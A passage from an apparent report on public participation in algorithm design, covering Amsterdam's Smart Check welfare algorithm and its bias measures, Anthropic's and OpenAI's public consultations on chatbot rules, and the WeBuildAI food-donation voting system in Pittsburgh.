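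The city had consulted the Participation Council, but, as is usual in AI projects, the Council had no power to reject the system. Amsterdam's elected city council had even less say at this stage. Its members first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said it was clear that the city council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. This supports the Participation Council's complaint about democratic control.

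### How "valuable input" described an objection

Two descriptions of Smart Check say that the Participation Council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm", but neither page mentions that the Council had asked the city to discontinue it. One is in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, where the city presents Smart Check as an example for its own staff and mentions that it eventually discontinued the algorithm. The other is the entry for Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, which the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences lists among its researchers' media coverage. The university filed that entry under Hans de Zwart, one of its researchers, who had also advised the city to stop.

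Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives a different impression, stating that the Council "sharply criticized the project".

Both descriptions are accurate. The Council knowingly took part and its advice changed the design, but it also advised the city not to use the algorithm. Someone who read only the university's entry would probably assume that welfare recipients had helped to build a system they supported.

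The city published the Council's objection and all three reasons for it in its longer account on Openresearch.amsterdam, although that account concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in development. Only the one-sentence version omits the objection, but people are most likely to copy that version. It comes close to participation-washing because it presents a demand to end the project as a contribution to it.

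Openresearch.amsterdam's *Defining the "space for participation" in your AI project*, city guidance published after the pilot, might have prevented some of this. It tells staff to explain from the start what participants can change and which decisions the city has already made. In practice, the Council could change the variables but could not decide whether the project continued. If members had known that in 2021, they could have decided whether six months of meetings were worth their time.

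### Measuring wrongful flags

To test for bias, the city had to decide what counted as equal treatment. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the original model as counts per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants the model flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Applicants who needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |

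The city chose a measure called the false positive share, which is the percentage of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It was 13.7 per cent for Dutch applicants and 17.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, so the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants almost 30 per cent more often. Officials preferred this measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted every group to bear an equal share of that harm.

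The same figures can make the model look biased against Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's flags that were mistakes. It was 39.6 per cent (137 out of 346) for Dutch applicants and 33.3 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. The city thought this measure focused too narrowly on efficiency.

A third measure, the false positive rate, is the share of people the model flagged among those who needed no investigation. It was 25.9 per cent in the Dutch group and 43.9 per cent in the non-Dutch group, a much larger gap than the one the city was measuring.

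If the developers had reduced the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137, the two groups would have been equal on the city's measure. But only 403 non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong, so each would have had a 34 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy all of these measures at once.

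Choosing a measure is the kind of decision Wong wants people to make democratically, but Amsterdam officials made it. IJmker later said that the city had never settled political questions such as "What is bias?", and that nobody could put them into a checklist.

### Reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the original model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

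The developers tried to correct the model's bias by reweighting the training data, so that past cases no longer counted equally. Among cases that had warranted investigation, they gave less weight to those involving people with non-Western nationalities and more weight to those involving people with Western nationalities. For cases that hadn't needed investigation, they did the reverse. If a problem case counts as 0.8 of a case and a problem-free one as 1.2, a group with equal numbers of each is treated as if 40 per cent of its applications had problems, rather than 50 per cent. The model will then give lower scores to characteristics common in that group, even though nationality isn't one of its inputs.

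Reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The developers didn't try to correct other biases, and the one against men remained. Among people who needed no investigation, the model had already been more likely to flag parents than non-parents, and reweighting widened that gap. In a letter to the city, De Zwart warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against those in certain neighbourhoods.

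But the city was satisfied with the results. In internal tests the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, so the team tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. In the pilot the model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, as the table shows.

| Who screened the applications | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
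|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that warranted one. A low threshold probably explains the extra investigations, since problems were far more common in the model's training data than in real life. The city could have raised the threshold, but the low threshold wouldn't explain why the bias had reversed.

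Openresearch.amsterdam describes the pilot more favourably, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its code and the aggregate results, so its account has better support. However, those results came from the city, which couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures.

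The two accounts of bias may conflict less than they seem to, because the pilot was small. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men. If the rate for women were 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 146 of them. A gap at least that large would appear by chance in about one in twelve pilots, even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. Such a result would be weak evidence of discrimination, but it wouldn't show that the model was fair either.

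### Why the project stopped

In early November 2023 De Zwart formally recommended ending Smart Check, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city said it did so because it couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. De Koning and others on the team wanted about twelve more months to improve the model.

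Groot Wassink told a later meeting that a pilot showing that the algorithm "contained enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to object. The city council asked for an extra technical session, then endorsed the decision in April 2024.

The Participation Council's objection wasn't enough to stop the project, which the city continued for another twenty months. The pilot results probably mattered most, because the team had always expected the project to end if it couldn't correct the bias. But the city could have raised the threshold and kept testing despite those results. Politics helps explain why it didn't, since after the childcare benefits scandal few politicians would have wanted to defend another welfare algorithm that might discriminate. The Council may have added to that pressure by putting its concerns on record, but politicians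 had the same warning from De Zwart and the scandal itself.

By then the Council no longer existed. The city council had abolished it in January 2024 because, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the system wasn't working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the Council's objection led to its abolition. The city planned to consult organisations representing welfare recipients while it prepared a replacement.

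### The city's defence

De Koning said the city had taken a scientific approach by testing whether Smart Check would work without committing to use it. Much evidence supports this defence. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare algorithm disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam tested both its model and its caseworkers for bias, and handed over its code as soon as journalists asked. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the aggregate results. The city itself collected and released most of the evidence against Smart Check.

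The defence is weaker for the live pilot. The earlier tests had no consequences for applicants, but a wrongful flag in the pilot could lead to an investigation, and the city went ahead after the applicants' representatives had told it to stop.

After ending the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, so the welfare system still wasn't fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the Participation Council had always said so. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

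Welfare recipients therefore gained little from the project. It cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and IJmker suggested that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, constant paperwork and its distrust of the people it supports. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Unlike the Citizen Budget Advisors in Grand Rapids, who had been able to replace their city's question with a better one, the Participation Council could only comment on the solution Amsterdam had chosen.

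### The Dutch debate in 2026

The national government set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal. In May 2026 the commission published *Principes voor profilering*, which urged public bodies to stop their current data-driven profiling and limit its spread. The commission found that people often don't know the government is profiling them, and that the groups most affected have little influence over these systems. It also found little evidence that profiling works better than other methods. If the government continues profiling, the commission wants it to prove that the practice doesn't discriminate.

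Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the group behind the report, also directs a university lab that Amsterdam had consulted about Smart Check. In UvA's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), Ghebreab recommends checking people at random, or everyone where possible, and says research has found random sampling at least as effective as profiling.

Amsterdam's figures make that claim doubtful for welfare applications, at least if effectiveness means problems found per check. If the Participation Council's estimate of 3 per cent is about right, 100 random checks would find about three cases of fraud and trouble about 97 honest people. Caseworkers find problems, including innocent mistakes, in somewhat less than half of the applications they send for investigation. But random checks expose every applicant to the same risk, and the results show how common problems are in each group, which records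 of past suspicions can't do. Checking everyone is fair in the same way but can be very intrusive. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant's home.

Other Dutch experts would allow some profiling. Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that has reviewed algorithms for government ministries, concluded that officials could profile welfare recipients under strict conditions, provided the system ignores protected characteristics such as gender.

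The government hasn't yet decided what to do. The commission repeated its recommendation in its final report in June, according to Delta's *Commission*. Beckerman's *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026) asked parliament to demand that the government carry it out. According to DutchNews (2026), the home affairs minister had already refused to make public bodies use the commission's discrimination test, in which staff examine their own procedures for unfair treatment. In a ministerial letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen (2026), the government promised to answer the profiling report and the final report together. In October, Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026) was still discussing the planning of that response.

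## Public input into the rules of chatbots at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amsterdam knew whom Smart Check would affect, and a council already represented them. People in almost every country use general-purpose chatbots for almost any purpose, and the companies that make them have no such council to consult. Company staff write the rules for how the chatbots should answer, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each asked about a thousand members of the public what those rules should be.

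### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, most of these were instructions for a grader model to choose between two answers to the same prompt, for example by picking the less threatening one. Training then rewarded answers like the ones the grader chose. Anthropic employees compiled the 58 principles, taking some from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting the chatbot's values.

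That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that promotes public input into technology, asked Americans to draft an alternative. The two organisations recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative sample by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They couldn't do the same for race because they depended on the company's demographic data.

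The researchers also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced confused and off-topic answers. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans already knew of ChatGPT. But knowing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about generative AI and discussing it. The sample is better described as representing Americans who were already following AI. Chatbots can affect other Americans just as much, for example when a benefits office uses one to answer their questions.

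Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding out what large groups think. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Unlike the telephone survey in Grand Rapids, this process let people propose ideas the organisers hadn't thought of.

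The organisers then made most of the remaining decisions. CIP removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, including a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model couldn't do. This left 275 statements. The researchers worked down from the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose the same number as in Anthropic's constitution because they weren't sure their training method would work with a very different one. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. Roughly half the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

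### How Polis scores agreement

Polis doesn't simply count votes. It first sorts participants into opinion groups by how similarly they vote, and in this experiment it found two. It then multiplies together the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with a statement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Each additional group would add another term to the product. The score ranges from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in every group does. Because the terms are multiplied, strong support in one group can't fully make up for weak support in another. Suppose 700 people are in group A and 300 in group B, and they vote on two statements.

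| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should put the common good before individual preferences | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| The AI should ask a question before giving a long answer | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second scores twice as high because both groups moderately support it.

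Neither would have entered the public constitution, where the lowest qualifying score was about 0.72. A statement could reach that with about 85 per cent agreement in both groups, or with at least 72 per cent in one if the other was unanimous. So either group could keep a statement out if enough of its members disagreed or passed. Two real statements failed for lack of consensus between the groups. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

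Huang and colleagues say this scoring helps to protect against the "tyranny of the majority", while *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The first description fits a minority that forms its own opinion group, such as the 300 people in group B, who are outnumbered but can block a statement. The second fits people who can't block a statement because they are too few, or too scattered, to form a group.

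### What happens to a small minority

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 participants are blind, 14 in group A and 6 in group B. All 20 agree with the statement that the AI should describe in words every image it produces. Half of the sighted participants also agree, and the other half pass because they have never thought about it. Nobody votes against the statement, but agreement is 51 per cent in each group, so it scores 0.26 and fails.

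Suppose somebody proposes that the AI should answer with pictures wherever it can. All 20 blind participants disagree and everybody else agrees. Agreement is 98 per cent in each group, which gives a score of 0.96, equal to the highest in the real experiment. Polis forms groups from votes on all the statements, and blind participants may vote differently from one another on the other statements, so they may not end up in a group of their own. If they did, their unanimous opposition would bring the score down to about zero.

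A small minority can therefore get a rule adopted only if most other people support it too. Three similar statements from participants about disability had that support, and they became a principle favouring answers that are "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities".

The researchers' own starting statements included proposals that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and respect non-Western perspectives. Neither is among the final 75 principles, and Huang and colleagues don't explain why. Yet four of the 58 principles in Anthropic's own constitution, reproduced in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), require the model to avoid offending people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. Anthropic's staff had considered these people, though without consulting them, whereas a sample of Americans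 has little reason to do so.

The public constitution calls for treating everyone equally well and for accepting people of all races, religions and economic backgrounds, which is closer to equal treatment than to equity. We would expect this from a rule that requires broad agreement, because most people can support treating everybody well, while giving priority to some groups is bound to divide them.

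The researchers chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, to protect privacy and to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. These are reasonable concerns, but the published analysis therefore doesn't show whether, for example, poorer participants disagreed with rules that richer ones liked.

### Lower measured bias

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The clearest difference was in social bias, which the researchers measured with BBQ, a test whose questions can't be answered from the information provided. For example, a model might read about two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and have to say which was bad at the job. A model that picks the wheelchair user without evidence is relying on a stereotype.

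The model with the public constitution had lower bias scores than the standard one in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic called the difference "clear but small". The models were about equally good at language and mathematics tests:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
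| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness rating (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows come from human raters who compared answers. A 22-point lead means a rater would prefer the standard model's answer about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues describe this gap in harmlessness as only just statistically significant, whereas Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference.

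The model trained on public input matched American political opinions less well than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model trained on public input refused to give political opinions more often. Participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer opinion polls as people do.

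The bias scores are encouraging, but all nine improvements come from one pair of models, so they are not independent evidence. The experiment also compares two texts, so it can't isolate the effect of involving the public in writing one of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the line about disability may have reduced bias, but an employee could have written the same line; the survey's contribution was to show that it was missing.

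Nobody directly measured how closely the models followed their principles, either. In February 2025, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers still hadn't investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle in its constitution. Some of the public's principles would be hard to follow anyway. One favours answers "without filter" and another is against giving advice on breaking the law, so they conflict when somebody asks how to pick a neighbour's lock. The constitution didn't rank them, so which one prevailed depended on the model.

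Even a large drop in a bias score wouldn't establish equity. BBQ doesn't measure whether blind users can complete a task as quickly as sighted ones, or whether the people a chatbot serves worst can afford the better version. A research model also can't give its participants or anyone else a fairer service until people use it.

### What reached Claude

The survey's instructions told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but Claude itself continued to use the constitution that Anthropic's employees had compiled. The following year, Anthropic said it had added a principle from the research that encouraged respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

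That change affected software with many users, and it began with suggestions from members of the public. On the scale of influence, though, participants were only consulted, because they had no say in whether Claude would use the experimental constitution, even though they greatly influenced its wording. A more representative sample would have made the answers a better guide to American opinion without giving participants any more power over the product.

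Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving its constitution away from a simple list of principles. Outsiders can at least check whether a list still includes a line the public proposed, but the effect of one suggestion is harder to trace in a document that explains the company's reasoning at length.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's rules are in a public document called the Model Spec. The company piloted public input with about 1,000 people, but cautioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that these pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It reported on a larger effort in *Collective alignment* (August 2025).

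OpenAI's roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya, with about a third in the United States. The sample was more varied than Anthropic's, but because participants had to be able to read English, it didn't represent the world or even those 19 countries.

Each participant looked at 5 to 20 chatbot prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, rated criteria for a good answer and could write criteria of their own. They didn't vote on rules or read the Model Spec.

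OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the model on human preference data, which might explain the agreement regardless of the Model Spec's content.

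Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to an internal review. The consultancy site OwnYourAI lists three outcomes in its *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | The existing wording was open to interpretation |
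| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | It could enable individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it but wanted more work on safeguards |

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports an update to the guidelines on political content. OpenAI said it would include the adopted changes in the next version of the Model Spec.

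In these three cases, OpenAI changed the text only where the public wanted a clearer statement of what the rules already allowed. The public and the company agreed about erotica, but the company still decided when to act on that agreement. When they disagreed about tailored political content, the company's view prevailed. OpenAI had said that proposals to change a rule would be less likely to succeed the more authority the rule carried in the Model Spec.

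The refusal may well have been right. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they could easily miss the harm of sending ten million persuasive messages, each tailored to its reader. The people such messages would mislead weren't ranking the answers. If participants had controlled the decision, they might have approved a rule that harmed others.

Another omission is harder to justify. OpenAI inferred general rules from participants' reactions to particular answers but never showed them the rules. It admits that its interpretation may therefore not match what they meant. The planners in Grand Rapids had checked their drafts with residents, and OpenAI could have done the same with only one more survey.

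### The rounds of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published the criteria that participants had written and rated, in two versions (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). The full version contains about 15,000 criteria, many of them conflicting, for 986 requests. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request, so that others can score a chatbot's answers against them.

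The full version gives unpopular concerns some weight. It multiplies a criterion's average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one participant writes a criterion and is the only person to rate it, giving it 10, it counts for 10. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average counts for 12, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Adding up the ratings instead would give 10 and 96.

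Much of this is missing from the core version, which Hitzig and colleagues say often reflects the biases of the group's dominant perspectives. For example, one request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. One criterion in the full version was that the answer should include the Islamic context. The core version left this out but kept a suggestion to use simple analogies.

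To check the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. People preferred the answer with the higher score just over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75 per cent of the time, so the criteria predict the group's overall preferences much better than any one person's.

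Hitzig and colleagues present the data as a tool for research and debate, and stress that the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company changes the rules themselves. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company says public feedback has led to many changes, but the public has no vote on them.

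Anthropic has consulted far more people about much broader subjects. In June, Anthropic (2026) published the results of a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. Of these, 48 per cent ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64 per cent feared that people would lose their jobs because of it. The company has also surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), published in July, invites the public to send in questions, such as who decides the rules for AI. The company promises to report publicly what it does in response.

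These surveys include many more people than the 2023 experiment, but participants don't propose or vote on rules for Claude. A person who reports a fear of losing their job gives Anthropic useful information, but the company could respond in many ways, or hardly at all, and still say it had listened to 52,000 people.

### Why company consultations stay limited

For *Going Public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. Interviewees generally believed participation could help make AI more beneficial to society. But it was expensive, individual teams pursued it separately, and companies had little incentive to be open about it. Some worried about exploiting participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that the labs' participation projects gave participants no decision-making power and had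 little lasting effect on the labs.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been more open than this would suggest, since both published data and described their failures. But the finding about power still fits, because staff at both companies decided which public proposals to use.

A company could choose to give participants a binding vote, but it would find it harder to get useful input on a model that is meant to work everywhere. *Participation in the age of foundation models*, by Suresh and colleagues, calls this limit a "participatory ceiling". People contribute most when they can discuss a particular use that they understand. Nurses can say a great deal about software that summarises patients' notes on their ward. If they are asked to write rules for a chatbot that also drafts contracts and helps children with homework, they may be able to suggest little more than that it be honest and kind. Many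 of the 75 public principles are similarly general, including instructions to choose the response that is "most friendly" or "least scary".

Suresh and colleagues therefore recommend involving people closer to where they will use a model, either within a field such as healthcare or journalism or in a single application. Participants could then decide more specific questions, though they would still depend on a general model that its maker can change.

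Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation: Who benefits from “inclusion” in Generative AI?*, argue that developers are seldom explicit about the benefits and harms that members of marginalised groups can expect from taking part. Suppose speakers of a minority language spend a week correcting how a chatbot describes their festivals. Their corrections improve the company's product. The speakers might get more respectful answers, or they might lose work as guides because a tourist agency now uses the chatbot instead, and they couldn't predict which from the company's promise of inclusion.

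### The case for limited input

The companies can reply that the realistic alternative to a modest survey is usually no survey, in which case a few employees would make the same choices unobserved. Written rules at least give outsiders something to argue about, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* considers a constitution easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of the workers who rate chatbots' answers. Anthropic says in a policy memo that the same method could adapt a model to the needs of a particular community, which would avoid part of the problem that Suresh and colleagues describe.

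Small consultations also revealed problems in the companies' rules. The 2023 survey exposed a gap in Anthropic's rules about disability, and OpenAI learned where its Model Spec was unclear. Participants did not need any power to help find these problems, just as the Denver residents had none when they explained why their local shops mattered.

The methods have improved too. Huang and colleagues regretted that they hadn't shown participants examples of a chatbot's behaviour and suggested asking people to judge particular cases. Two years later, OpenAI did both, with participants from many more countries. Huang and colleagues also recommended letting participants discuss the issues and trying the method in communities outside the United States.

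These are good reasons to continue consultation as research, but they don't answer the objection that a company shouldn't organise public decisions about its own products. Better questions will give Anthropic and OpenAI a more accurate picture of what people want, but staff will still choose what to do about it. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed public input into how AI companies are governed, and that their work could do harm if it distracted from that.

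## A food charity's delivery algorithm: stakeholders represented by models

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public what chatbots should do, and staff then decided how to use the answers. Researchers working with a charity in Pittsburgh tried to remove that staff decision. They built a model of each participant's preferences and had the models vote on where to send donated food.

The charity, 412 Food Rescue, collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers choose the recipients, each handling more than 100 donations on a busy day. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that 20 per cent of recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Nobody had planned this; busy dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came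 to mind.

The charity wanted an algorithm to save dispatchers time and spread the food more fairly, but its staff weren't sure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to poorer ones can mean longer drives, and the charity has to find volunteers willing to make them.

### Twenty-three participants

Staff emailed the charity's contacts, and the researchers answered replies in the order they arrived while trying to recruit people with varied experience. The 23 participants were six donors, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one), eight people from recipient organisations, and all three employees who oversaw the matching. The researchers offered them $10 an hour. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about themselves had at least a bachelor's degree.

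Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions that described two possible recipients and asked which should get a donation. One might be a ten-minute drive away in a fairly comfortable area, and the other 35 minutes away in a poor one. The descriptions used eight factors, including travel time, poverty rate, the organisation's size and how long ago it had last received food. From the answers, software estimated how much weight the person gave each factor:

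score = (weight₁ × factor₁) + (weight₂ × factor₂) + … + (weight₈ × factor₈)

Suppose someone's weights are −3 for travel time and 4 for poverty, both measured from 0 to 1. If nothing else differs, a nearby organisation with a travel time of 0.2 and poverty of 0.3 scores 0.6. A distant one with values of 0.6 and 0.9 scores 1.8, so the model ranks it higher. The model can rank every other organisation the same way.

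Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen people completed all the individual sessions and compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten preferred the model that the software had learned from their answers, and five preferred their own rules. On 50 new questions, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83 per cent of people's choices. For one volunteer, the learned model predicted only 56 per cent, barely better than chance, while that person's written rules predicted 80 per cent.

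### How the models vote

The models vote by Borda count. Each model ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. With three candidates, the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The candidate with the most points wins.

Suppose a dispatcher, a volunteer and the manager of a church kitchen each rank three possible recipients.

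| Recipient | Dispatcher's points | Volunteer's points | Kitchen manager's points | Total with equal votes | Total if the dispatcher counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | **5** |
| Youth club | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Food pantry | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** | 4 |

The food pantry wins if all three people's rankings count equally, but the shelter wins if the dispatcher's ranking counts twice, even though two of the three put the pantry first. The same people take part and give the same answers in both cases, so a list of participants would not show the difference in their influence.

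The real weights were also unequal. The researchers asked participants how much each group's opinion should count, and averaged the replies of 15 people:

| Group | Participants | Group's share of the vote (%) | Share per participant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

An employee's model therefore counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. All but one participant wanted the weights to depend on people's roles, and most gave staff the largest share because staff knew the whole operation. Even the donors thought donors should count least. Asking participants about the weights was better than having the organisers impose unequal ones, but it still left recipient organisations with about a quarter of the vote.

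*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using a similar vote to govern AI systems assembled from models that many people contribute, and notes that votes could be weighted by how much each model contributes to the results. This weighting could favour people who can afford to build better models.

The researchers chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates mistakes in the models. Procaccia, one of the WeBuildAI researchers, explains in the lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) that random errors in predicting people's rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two candidates whose true scores are far enough apart. The Borda count doesn't protect against an error that all the models share, such as leaving out a factor that matters to everyone.

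The dispatcher makes the final choice from the twelve highest-scoring organisations. For each one, the dispatcher sees an explanation of its score and how each group ranked it. Most participants wanted a person to keep this role. One employee said a computer would never know which recipient loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

### A simulation with past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the voting system on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018, comparing its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

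| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least (%) | about 5 | about 20 |
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area (%) | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
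| Median distance (miles) | 6.15 | 5.5 |

The Gini index is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. The models distributed food much more evenly and sent somewhat more of it to poorer areas, without making journeys longer.

These results come from a simulation, which excluded organisations that were closed or couldn't take a particular type of food but didn't model whether the others would accept a donation. Real dispatchers have to find an organisation that will accept the food, and some of the small ones that did well in the simulation might have declined or missed the call.

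The results also don't show how much the participants improved the algorithm, because the researchers didn't compare it with one that experts had designed alone. Choosing recipients at random, which requires no consultation, produced an even lower Gini index of 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' values affected the results, since random choice would not favour those areas, but an engineer could also have programmed the algorithm to favour them.

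Experts designed a later system in Indiana without a vote. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the software, which directs truck drivers carrying rejected loads of food to food banks. Psomas had also worked on WeBuildAI. The software finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person it serves. In simulations for Indiana, food per person became almost equal across food banks, while drivers travelled on average 12 per cent farther than their best route. The system went into use in April 2024.

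The Indiana researchers had already chosen equal food per person as their standard of fairness, while in Pittsburgh, as in the kidney debate, people still had to decide on one.

### What the charity uses now

In 2019 Lee and colleagues described deploying the system as their next step. In April 2020 Rubinstein reported in *Dynamic Management of Food Redistribution for 412 Food Rescue* that dispatchers still looked for nearby organisations themselves and contacted them one by one until one accepted.

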